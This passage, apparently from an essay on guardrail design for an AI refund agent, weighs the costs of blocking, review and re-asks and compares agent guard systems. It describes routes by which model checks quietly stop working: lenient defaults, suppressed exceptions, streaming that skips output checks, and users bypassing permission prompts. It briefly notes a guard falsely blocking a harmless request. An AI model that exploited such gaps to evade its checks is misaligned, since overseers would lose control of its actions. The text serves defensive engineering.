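Research on pattern recognition offers a way to combine severity and confidence. When a character-recognition program has low confidence about whether a mark is a 3 or an 8, it can pass the mark to a person. Researchers call this the reject option, where "reject" means withholding a decision rather than blocking anything. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two early papers on it by Chow, from 1957 and 1970.

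Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and *c* for declining. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the program should decline when *p* is less than 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.1, it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so declining is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.5.

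The choice after a fail verdict on an output is similar, but the two kinds of error have different costs. Let *q* be the probability that the verdict is correct, *L* the loss from delivering a violation and *B* the cost of blocking a good output. Let *h* be the cost of a review and *m* the share of violations that the reviewer approves. For the refund desk, *q* is 0.65. Suppose *L* is $500, *B* is $40 and *h* is $3, for three minutes of a reviewer's time.

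| Response | Average cost per alarm | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and log | *qL* | $325 |
| Block | (1 − *q*)*B* | $14 |
| Review | *h* + *mqL* | $3 + $325*m* |

If *L* and *B* both equal 1 and the reviewer never makes a mistake, this is Chow's rule with *c* = *h*.

For simplicity, the formulas assume that reviewers never reject a good refund, that waiting for a review does no harm, and that blocking a real violation does no harm. The last assumption fails when the customer has a valid claim and only the amount is wrong, because blocking then denies the customer the refund they are owed.

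Review costs less than blocking only if 3 + 325*m* is below 14, so the miss rate *m* must be below about 3.4%. That is a demanding standard, since airport screeners missed 12% of planted threats and Claude Code's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. At these costs, relying on one ordinary reviewer would leave the shop worse off than blocking every flagged refund.

Adding a second reviewer could make review cost less than blocking. If each reviewer misses 12% of violations, their mistakes are independent, and the second reads only what the first approved, the average cost is about $9 per alarm. If each misses 24%, as people did with the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' test, the cost is about $23. The real benefit would be smaller, because two people who see the same misleading screen will tend to make the same mistake.

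Solving the formulas for *q* gives the range in which review is cheapest:

*h* / [(1 − *m*)*L*] < *q* < (*B* − *h*) / (*B* + *mL*)

If a reviewer misses 5% of violations, the shop should send them any output with a 0.6% to 57% chance of being a violation. It should pass outputs below that range and block those above it. If the reviewer misses 25%, the upper limit falls to 22%. Reviewers are therefore most useful for doubtful alarms, while a program can block the near-certain ones without review.

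The costs can also vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost of declining for each input, although *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume a constant cost. The refund desk could easily set *L* based on the size of each payment.

### Adding repairs and re-asks

A repair costs almost nothing to run, but a wrong correction still delivers a violation. If the repair corrects a share *s* of real violations and leaves good outputs unharmed, its average cost is *q*(1 − *s*)*L*. With the refund desk's figures, this is below the $14 cost of blocking only if *s* is above about 96%. Clamping a $700 refund to the $500 limit would correct a far smaller share.

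A re-ask has some protection because the check runs again. Suppose the check misses a share *b* of bad outputs, the model call costs *k*, and the shop blocks anything that fails twice. If good refunds always pass the second time, the average cost is

*k* + *q*(1 − *s*)*bL*

With *k* = $0.10 and *b* = 10%, re-asking costs $6.60 per alarm if it corrects 80% of violations. If it corrects none, it costs $32.60, because the check misses some of the bad second attempts. Re-asking is cheaper than blocking immediately only if it corrects more than about 57% of violations.

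The same reasoning supports limiting the number of attempts. If the first re-ask corrects 60% of violations and a second would correct none of the rest, the second would add nearly $12 to the average cost, all of it from bad refunds that pass the check.

A second failure also changes the chance that the refund is a real violation, but the size of the change depends on the check. If the check's false alarms are random, nearly all good refunds pass on the second try, and about 98% of refunds that fail twice are violations, so blocking them costs little. If the check is a fixed rule that wrongly fails the same good refunds every time, only about 40% of refunds that fail twice are violations. Blocking then costs $24 per case, while using a reviewer who misses 5% of violations costs $13.

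### Why a curt reply ends up in the log

Suppose a curt reply costs the shop an average of $0.50 in lost goodwill, and 65% of the alarms about tone are true. Logging then costs about $0.33 per alarm. A review costs at least $3, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if every alarm were true. Blocking costs perhaps $5 whether or not the alarm is true, because the customer gets no answer.

Re-asking compares more closely with logging. If a re-ask costs $0.10 in computing and waiting time and corrects 70% of curt replies, its average cost is about $0.20. But a rewritten reply can also lose or change a fact, as some tweets did when Singhvi and colleagues used re-asks to remove hashtags. If such an error costs $10, re-asking is better than logging only if it introduces one in fewer than about 1.3% of replies. Without evidence that the error rate is that low, the shop should keep logging curt replies.

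### Five faults at the refund desk

The table applies this reasoning to more serious faults. The attempt limits count repairs or re-asks after the first failure.

| Fault | First response | Attempt limit | Final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed date | Repair if only one date is plausible; otherwise re-ask | 1 repair or 2 re-asks | Escalate, with the record on hold |
| Exposed card number | Mask the number and check the reply again | 1 repair | Block the reply and send a stock message |
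| Unsupported reason | Re-ask, quoting the customer's message | 1 re-ask | Escalate |
| Wrong amount | Block the payment and re-ask, with the order details | 1 re-ask | Escalate, with the payment on hold |
| Payment to an unknown account | Block the payment | None | Halt the run and alert staff |

A malformed date usually does little harm, so a second re-ask is a reasonable risk. Any repair has to meet the conditions for a silent repair, which exclude an ambiguous date such as "03/04/2026".

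Exposing a card number is severe and irreversible, but masking it is simple. A false alarm might hide a long order number, which would annoy the customer but do little harm. The shop should therefore mask anything that looks like a card number, even when the match is uncertain.

An unsupported reason is one that the customer's message doesn't back up, such as "damaged" when the customer only changed their mind. The model can reread the message, but it could also invent a better-sounding reason, so it should get only one more attempt. If the message gives no reason, a person can ask the customer.

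When the amount is wrong, the customer may still be owed money, so escalation is a better option than the simple formula suggests, provided the payment stays on hold until someone decides.

If an attacker prompted a payment to an unknown account, the agent's next actions could add to the loss, so the agent gets no retries. Staff should contact the customer using the details on the original order, because the attacker may have supplied any contact details given in the conversation.

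### What industrial alarms add

Chemical plants and refineries faced a similar problem with alarms long before language models. *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), from the standards body ISA, defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator HSE, lists the principles that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. By this standard, a failed check that nobody has to act on should be logged and kept out of everyone's queue.

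Engineers apply the principle through a process called rationalization. According to ISA, they record each alarm's cause, its consequence and the operator's action, then give it a priority. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* adds the question of how quickly the operator must respond. For the unknown-account check, the shop might record:

- cause: the payment account doesn't match the order;
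- consequence: the shop loses the refund, and the attacker may try again;
- action: phone the customer on the number in the order;
- deadline: four hours.

If the team can't fill in the action, it isn't ready to send that alarm to a person.

An alarm's priority usually depends on its worst consequence, adjusted for urgency, as in the matrix from E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*. Blocking first makes many alarms less urgent. For example, once the shop has put a payment on hold, the reviewer only has to decide before the customer loses patience.

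High-priority alarms work only if they are rare. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* recommends that about 5% of the alarms operators actually receive be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. For the refund desk's 278 alarms a day, that would be about 14 high, 42 medium and 222 low. But Hills, in a dissertation on one company's alarms, found that the high-priority share averaged five to six times the standard limit. At that rate, the refund desk would get 70 to 83 high-priority alarms a day, and staff would have trouble finding the few that mattered most.

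The industrial matrix ranks alarms by consequence and urgency. For language models, it also needs a term for the chance that an alarm is false, which is 35% at the refund desk. The shop should use the cost rule to decide whether a reviewer should read a case, and the matrix to decide which case to read first.

### When several checks disagree

One refund can pass the check on its date, fail the check on its reason and fail the check on its account. The system then needs a rule for choosing between the responses. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, describe a simple one. Each check in their framework for guarding agents reports only whether it found a violation. The developer's settings turn each violation into one of three interventions:

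1. block, which stops the action;
2. confirmation, which pauses it until the user approves;
3. reflection, which gives the agent feedback without blocking.

If no check finds a violation, the action goes ahead. If several checks find one, MAS-Guard applies the most restrictive intervention, without taking a vote or using another model to decide.

This rule is predictable, and it suits checks that look for different things, since a correct date doesn't make a refund to an attacker's account any safer. The refund desk would need to add repair to the order, between logging and blocking, so that the system never repairs the date on a payment it should stop.

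The weakness is that false alarms add up. If each of *k* checks wrongly fails 1% of good outputs and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one fails a good output is 1 − 0.99^*k*, or 9.6% for ten checks. If any failure blocks the refund, the shop would hold up about 940 of its 9,800 good refunds a day. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each of the ten checks would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

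When several checks look for the same violation, a vote can work better. Suppose the shop has three independent checks, each of which misses 10% of bad refunds and flags 1% of good ones. The table uses the same $500 and $40 costs as before.

| Rule for blocking | Bad refunds paid per day | Good refunds blocked per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 20 | 98 | $13,920 |
| Any of the three fails | 0.2 | 291 | about $11,700 |
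| At least two of the three fail | 5.6 | 3 | about $2,900 |

The vote lets through a few more bad refunds but blocks almost no good ones. Real checks often make the same mistakes, so the shop should compare these rules on its own labelled refunds before choosing one.

Kachuee and colleagues tuned each of their main checks to keep its false alarm rate at or below 1%. The checks cover different events, such as a user's message, a tool call or a tool's result, so false alarms accumulate more over a run than on a single event.

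In tests with an agent built on GPT-5.6-Terra, MAS-Guard cut successful attacks from 27.1% to 4.8%, while success on harmless tasks fell only slightly, from 50.0% to 48.4%. With two other models, that success rate fell by 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points. MAS-Guard still raised some clear false alarms. In one harmless case, a check blocked a request for documents as excessive collection, although the request contained only authorised fields.

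These results don't test confirmation as a separate response, because the experiments had no simulated user and any action that needed approval didn't happen. Kachuee and colleagues also warn that their attack rates aren't weighted by severity, so a leaked name may count as much as a stolen file.

The cost rule can also help compare whole systems. On one benchmark with a Grok-4.3 agent, 13.8% of attacks succeeded with MAS-Guard, and the agent completed 65.2% of harmless tasks. With ToolSafe, those figures were 1.0% and 49.1%. If a successful attack costs $500 and a failed harmless task costs $40, ToolSafe is the better choice only when more than about 9% of tasks are under attack, a rate few refund desks would face.

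### What if the costs are guesses?

Nobody knows these costs exactly, but the shop can test how much the uncertainty matters by changing one figure at a time. The first row uses the original figures and a reviewer who misses 5% of violations.

| Assumption | Pass | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $325 | $14.00 | $19.25 | Block |
| Loss from a violation halved | $163 | $14.00 | $11.13 | Review |
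| Loss from a violation doubled | $650 | $14.00 | $35.50 | Block |
| Cost of a wrong block halved | $325 | $7.00 | $19.25 | Block |
| Cost of a wrong block doubled | $325 | $28.00 | $19.25 | Review |
| Reviewer's miss rate halved | $325 | $14.00 | $11.13 | Review |
| Reviewer's miss rate doubled | $325 | $14.00 | $35.50 | Block |
| Cost of a review doubled | $325 | $14.00 | $22.25 | Block |
| 50% of alarms true | $250 | $20.00 | $15.50 | Review |
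| 80% of alarms true | $400 | $8.00 | $23.00 | Block |

The objection is right about the choice between blocking and review, which changes in four of the nine variations. But choosing wrongly between those two costs at most $21.50 per alarm in this table, while passing the refund costs at least 14 times as much as the best response in every row. Passing would be cheapest only if the average loss from a bad refund were below about $5, roughly a hundredth of the $500 guess. Rough figures are enough to rule out log-only mode for payments. To choose between blocking and review, the shop should first measure its reviewers' miss rate with planted cases, since that rate matters a great deal and is fairly easy to obtain.

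Errors in *q* are harder to notice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are fully known, and cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. A filter's score isn't necessarily a probability, and *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, a page on Microsoft's Learn site, warns against reading the scores from OpenAI's moderation service as probabilities. A team can instead use the labels from a log-only trial to find what share of alarms are true at each score.

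It should also do this separately for each kind of alarm, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose 95% of unknown-account alarms are true but only 30% of unsupported-reason alarms are, and both would cost the shop the same. With a reviewer who misses 5%, blocking costs $2 for the first kind and review costs about $27. For the second kind, blocking costs $28 and review costs $10.50. A shop that used the overall rate of 65% would block both.

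## How soft modes turn into disabled checks

A soft mode is any setting that lets a system deliver, or act on, an output that failed a check. Log-only mode is the obvious example, and a team may have good reasons to use it for a while. But teams also end up in soft modes without choosing them, or leave a temporary one in place for years. If that happened to the payment check, the refund desk would pay all 200 bad refunds a day, just as it would with no check, while the staff assumed the check was working.

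### A default that did nothing

Before version 0.6.0, Guardrails AI's default action for a failed check was `noop`. If a developer added a check on payment amounts without choosing an action, Guardrails AI ran the check but still returned the bad amounts, with only a flag to show that they had failed. It changed the default to `exception` because new users found the old one unintuitive and were confused about whether their checks were working.

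The new default makes a forgotten setting obvious because the program stops at the first failure. But upgrading can bring the old problem back. A program written for an earlier version may have no code to handle the exception, so it crashes on outputs it used to deliver. The developer can write that code or explicitly set the action to noop. Setting noop is quicker and leaves the program as lenient as before, although the choice is now visible in the code.

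### Results that nobody reads

In OpenAI's Guardrails library, a developer can add "suppress_tripwire=True" to a call to suppress the exception for a failed check. The library then returns the model's answer with a list of what each check found. OpenAI's sample code prints the name of any check that failed but doesn't withhold the answer, so a developer who copied it would have a log-only mode with no log except the text printed on the screen.

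A developer could easily add the setting while tracking down a bug and forget to remove it. It is also hard to spot, because it is set in the individual call rather than in the file that lists the checks. If the refund agent's program called the model in twenty places and one of those calls suppressed the exception, someone who reviewed only that file would conclude that all twenty were safe.

### Checks that streaming switches off

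TrueFoundry's gateway skips its output checks whenever an application requests a streamed reply, because those checks need the complete text. A developer who turns on streaming so that customers see replies sooner therefore also turns off the checks for leaked passwords and harmful content, even if an administrator has set them to "enforce". That setting doesn't change. The input checks still run, which can make all the checks appear to be working.

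TrueFoundry's documentation advises teams that need output checks to turn streaming off, or to run their own check once the application has assembled the full reply, though the customer may have read it by then. The gateway's traces show which checks ran on each request.

A team that watches only the number of failures could misread the change. If the shop moves 60% of its customer replies to streaming, the number of failed replies in the log falls by about 60%, and the agent appears to have improved greatly.

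### Users who turn off the questions

In Claude Code, an allow-rule lets certain commands run without the user's approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands. A narrow rule, such as one that lets a project's tests run, does little harm. But Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere.

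Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Almost half of users had in effect switched off approval for shell commands if the figures cover all active users, and about a quarter had if they cover only those with a rule. The share of users with an allow-rule was also growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 62% includes people who did so only once, and bypassing the prompts can be sensible in a disposable test environment that holds nothing of value. The lost protection may also have been small, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands when prompted.

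These users were no more careless than most people, but the check interrupted them constantly and almost always needlessly. The company Gusto told Anthropic that fatigue with permission requests was pushing its engineers toward bypassing them entirely. The same could happen at a refund desk. A reviewer tired of approving $20 exchanges might tick a box to allow all refunds from the agent, which would also let through a $700 payment a month later.

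Anthropic's automatic mode partly addresses this by suspending any allow-rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run. The classifier then checks the commands that the rule would have exempted. But the rule stays in the user's settings file and applies again when the user switches to another mode.

### Trials that never end

A log-only trial also becomes permanent if nobody decides to end it. Wu mentions that useful defences in the same agent system had stalled in shadow mode because their operators were cautious. Nobody knows how often this happens with model checks, but email also has a log-only mode, which researchers have measured for years.

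Anyone can send an email that appears to come from someone else's domain, such as a bank's. A standard called DMARC lets the owner of a domain publish a policy for messages that appear to come from it but fail authentication. The policy can be "none", which doesn't affect delivery, "quarantine", which sends the messages to spam, or "reject". The owner can also list an address where receiving servers send reports of failures. A policy of "none" is a log-only mode if the owner lists a report address, and produces no log otherwise.

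*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) scanned 100,000 popular domains daily from April to December 2025. At the start, 54,961 had a valid DMARC record.

| What the record did | Domains | Share of valid records |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement, no reports | 8,508 | 15.5% |
| No enforcement, with reports | 19,625 | 35.7% |
| Enforcement on part of the failing mail | 983 | 1.8% |
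| Enforcement on all failing mail | 25,845 | 47.0% |

The first two rows include domains that enforce a policy on their main address but leave invented subdomains open to attackers.

Over the eight months, 89% of the 100,000 domains, including those without a record, kept the same configuration. Of the 19,625 that monitored with reports, 2,225 (about 11%) had reached consistent enforcement by the end. At that pace, half of the original group would still be monitoring after nearly four years. It could take longer, because the owners who find enforcement easiest probably move first.

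Domains that receive reports seem more likely to move to full enforcement. At least 8% of those that started out monitoring with reports did so in a single step, compared with at most 4% of those that started with neither enforcement nor reports. The reports may have helped, or the owners who asked for them may have been more attentive.

The owners of 164 domains went from enforcing with reports back to monitoring. Another 185 domains went from no record to quarantining mail and then back to no record. Länge and colleagues think false alarms were probably the reason these 185 reverted, though their data can't establish this.

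A larger count from July 2026 looks worse. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found DMARC records on 458,467 of the million most popular domains. The most common record, on 58,064 of them, sets the policy to "none" and gives no report address. Another 32,682 domains have the same text without its final semicolon, so about one record in five is a copy of this starter text. Only 46.9% of the domains with a record enforced a policy, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. New domains that start with "none" would lower the share even if no owner stopped enforcing a policy.

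Google and Yahoo began to require DMARC records from bulk senders in 2024, but they accepted a policy of "none". Berezin concludes that a large part of the internet went no further. Sean Kamath, a reader of Berezin's article who runs mail servers for family, had considered quarantine but feared that it would make delivery problems worse. Kamath had no time to process the reports that might have shown whether it would.

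Larger organisations are more likely to enforce a policy. According to EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), more than 80% of the Fortune 500 do so, while more than half of the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing companies, remain at "none". EasyDMARC sells help with this problem, but the pattern fits Kamath's account, since somebody has to be paid to read the log.

Teams can also get stuck at partial enforcement. DMARC used to let domain owners apply a policy to a percentage of failing messages, but Länge and colleagues advise against this because an attacker can get through by sending more messages. The revised standard, announced in *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), deprecates the setting. A refund desk that enforced its check on a random 10% of refunds would have the same weakness if a fraudster could resubmit a blocked claim, so that stage needs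 an end date too.

### How far email resembles model checks

The shop has more reason to finish a trial than a domain owner has to enforce DMARC, because the shop pays for its own bad refunds. A domain owner who enforces DMARC risks losing real mail, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have received forged mail. Leaving a DMARC record in place also costs nothing, whereas a log-only check that calls a language model adds a monthly bill, which may prompt someone to ask what the check is for.

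Other differences make enforcement harder for the shop. Many of a domain owner's false alarms come from misconfigured senders, such as a newsletter company that doesn't authenticate its messages properly, and the owner can fix these one by one. But the refund check will raise false alarms for as long as it runs, so a shop that waits for a log without any will never start enforcing the check. A new model or prompt can also change the number of false alarms.

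Many owners with a bare "none" record probably never intended to run a trial and published the record only to get their mail delivered. Companies may well install model checks just to satisfy an auditor in the same way, but we can't tell from the DMARC figures how often that happens.

DMARC records are public, so anyone can count them, but only the company itself can see its log-only checks. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many model checks leave log-only mode. Wu's study directly records one that did, after a 26-day trial with criteria fixed in advance. By 5 October 2026, the check had produced another 56 daily records in enforcing mode, still without an alarm. The study shows that a small team can end a trial on schedule but not how common that is, and a researcher who has promised to publish the outcome has an unusually strong reason to finish.

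### Warnings that programmers ignored

Software developers have long used checks that report problems without stopping anything. Static analysis tools examine source code for likely bugs without running it, and many of their findings are only warnings. In 2006, Google began running one such tool, FindBugs, every night and listing the results on a dashboard. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), the tool found hundreds of bugs, but engineers rarely used the dashboard because it was outside their normal routine.

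Google then organised a one-week review in 2009, in which hundreds of engineers checked 3,954 of the tool's 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings they reviewed, but only 16% led to a fix. Many of the bugs were real but too minor to be worth fixing. A company that sends its staff a weekly list of failed outputs should expect a similar result unless it first removes the failures that nobody needs to act on.

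Google's book chapter on static analysis reports that developers also repeatedly ignored warnings from the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The company therefore stopped showing compiler warnings for its main languages. Instead, a check either stops the program from building or moves to code review, where a colleague can insist on a fix.

Letting individuals hide warnings caused a different problem, because users silenced faulty checks instead of reporting them. Google's code review tool once let each user suppress the results of particular checks. When Google removed that option, users immediately complained, and the company learned of faults it had missed. One check for C++ code, for example, had also been running on files in another language, where its results were useless.

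Suppressions also outlive their purpose. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 50.8% of the suppressions in ten Python projects no longer affected any warning. Developers usually removed a suppression within a few months or left it for a long time. Of the 1,537 suppressions they traced through the projects' histories, the researchers found 59 that may have unintentionally hidden at least 184 later warnings. A team that sets a check to noop because of one false alarm takes the same risk.

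Researchers disagree about how often false alarms are the reason people suppress warnings. Hu and colleagues list them among the common reasons, but *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of Java projects, found that they accounted for only a minor share of suppressions. So making a check more accurate may not be enough to stop people from silencing it.

### Soft modes that did lead to enforcement

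DMARC adoption was much faster where someone set a deadline. In October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to adopt a "reject" policy within a year. According to CIS's *DHS Issues Binding Operational Directive on Enhancing Email and Web Security*, agencies also had to send their DMARC reports to a central government office and report periodically on their progress.

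Fewer than 10% of federal domains had a "reject" policy when the order came out, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018). A year later, 851 of the 1,144 domains in Fortra's count, or 74%, had one (SecurityWeek, 2018). Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018) reported that at least 564 missed the deadline, which would make the share closer to 60%. Proofpoint found that the share of domains that only monitored fell from 37% in January 2018 to 10.9% around the deadline. That is a drop of about 70% in nine months, whereas only 11% of monitoring domains in Länge and colleagues' sample reached enforcement in eight months.

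The comparison makes the government look better than it should. Valimail's *Half of Federal Agencies on Track with DHS Email Requirement* found that 63% of the compliant domains weren't used for email. Their owners could reject everything without losing any real messages, just as the shop could block a payment tool that its agent never uses. If the same share applied to the 851 domains, only about 315 of them sent mail.

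Android phones use SELinux, which restricts what each part of the system may do and has a permissive mode that only logs violations. Google introduced SELinux in permissive mode in Android 4.3, enforced it for some parts of the system in version 4.4, and enforced it fully in version 5.0. According to the Android Open Source Project, developers can still put a new service in permissive mode while the rest of the system enforces its rules. They can't sell a phone that way, because the project doesn't support permissive mode on production devices and its compatibility tests check that enforcement is on.

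Before Google enforced a new compiler check, a team ran it over the company's whole codebase and fixed every existing instance of the problem, which removed the usual excuse for delay. The team then made the problem an error that stops the build. In a survey of engineers who had received such fixes, 57% were happy about them and 2% objected. The shop can't correct refunds that its agent hasn't proposed yet, but it can fix the false alarms it found during the trial and rewrite the instructions that cause the most common violations.

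Teams adopted some checks without being forced to. Google made these checks optional at first and turned them on for everyone once enough teams liked them. One suggested ways to make Java code more readable. Users worried that it would be too noisy, but later asked for more of its results.

### Testing five remedies

Each of the usual remedies works against some of these routes and fails against others.

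| Remedy | Lenient default or unread result | Check skipped | Prompts bypassed by users | Trial that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Only if something alerts the owner | Only if something alerts the owner | Only if the owner can see users' settings | Yes |
| Expiry date | No, because nobody knows to set one | No | Yes, if each exemption expires | Yes |
| Planted violations | Yes | Yes, if they take the same path | Only under the users' own settings | No, because the team already knows |
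| Count of failed outputs delivered | Yes | No, because there is no verdict to count | No, if the check never runs | Yes, because it shows the cost |
| Alert when a check stops running | No | Yes | Yes, if bypassed actions count as unchecked | No |

**A named owner** can act on complaints about a check. At Google, an engineer who finds a warning unhelpful can click "Not useful", which files a bug report with the team that owns the check. If the rate of such clicks goes above 10%, Google disables the check until its owners improve it. The check is disabled openly, and someone is responsible for bringing it back.

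An owner can't fix a fault that goes unreported. Wu's system had an attentive operator, but 67 of its checks still ran empty strings for months and so tested nothing.

**An expiry date** forces a decision about a trial. Fairvisor's incident mode already has one, and returning to a policy that was in force before the incident is fairly safe. But if enforcement began automatically when the shop's two-week trial expired, a new, unproven check could start holding up 98 good refunds a day. On the expiry date, the owner should have to enforce the check, remove it or extend the trial with a written reason. A second extension should need someone else's approval.

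The shop should give exemptions an expiry date too. The suppressions that Hu and colleagues studied mostly disappeared within months or stayed for a long time, so a limit of about three months would remove many stale ones without making developers renew exemptions constantly. For a payment rule, a week may be long enough.

**Planted violations** are the best defence against a check that only appears to work. The shop sends a test refund that must fail and confirms that the payment tool never receives it. One successful test before launch isn't enough, because a later change to streaming or to a single model call can disable the check. If the check stopped blocking refunds, the shop would pay 180 extra bad refunds a day. A daily test would limit the damage to about 180 bad refunds, and an hourly test to about 8.

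The test has to follow the same path as a real refund. Wu describes a critical alert that searched a log for a phrase the monitored program had never written. The alert's automated test passed because it supplied the phrase itself. In another case, the team repaired a fault and added 22 tests of the mechanism. All of them passed, but none examined what the user would see, and the repair had only moved the fault elsewhere. The refund desk should send test cases through every route customers use, with streaming on and off, and look at what comes out.

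A check that catches 90% of violations will also miss some planted ones. The shop could plant three clear violations an hour and raise the alarm only if the check misses all three. If the check's mistakes were independent, a working check would miss all three about once in 1,000 tries, or once every six weeks. A working check should never miss a violation of a fixed rule, such as a refund ten times the order total, so a single miss of that kind is enough to raise the alarm.

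Wu also tests each detector by switching it off and confirming that a known failure then goes undetected. This reveals any detector that has no effect because another one already catches the same failure.

**A count of failed outputs delivered** shows the effect of a soft mode. The count should be zero for an enforced payment check, but in log-only mode it is 278 a day at the refund desk. A manager who sees that figure every Monday may ask when the trial will end. The count should include outputs that the system delivered after its re-asks ran out. Outputs that went through because the check was down have no verdict, so they should be counted separately.

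The shop also has to compare the number of refunds paid with the number of verdicts logged, because a skipped check records no failure. If the agent pays 10,000 refunds and the log holds 9,400 verdicts, 600 refunds went out unchecked, including about 11 bad ones that the check would have caught. Wu learned to compare totals after a nightly report listed 19 sources as analysed in depth, when four of them had never reached the model.

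**An alert when a check stops running** covers faults that look like normal operation. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), Wu's earlier study of the same system, describes a daily job that the team had written, tested and deployed but never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. In another incident, the operating system blocked several diagnostic tools, and the software recorded their empty output as normal.

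If a check normally raises alarms often, a period without any may mean it has stopped working. The refund check raises about 12 alarms an hour. If they arrive at random and at a steady rate, an hour without any would happen by chance about once in 12 years, so the shop should investigate the first one. With the better model from earlier, which makes a tenth as many mistakes, the check would raise about 5 alarms an hour, and an hour without any would happen about every six days. For a check like Wu's, which went months without an alarm, a lack of alarms doesn't show whether the check is running, so the system has to record every run, including those that find nothing, and send an alert when a run is missing.

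That alert should come from a separate machine. Wu's check and the program that monitored it ran on the same computer, so both stopped when it shut down.
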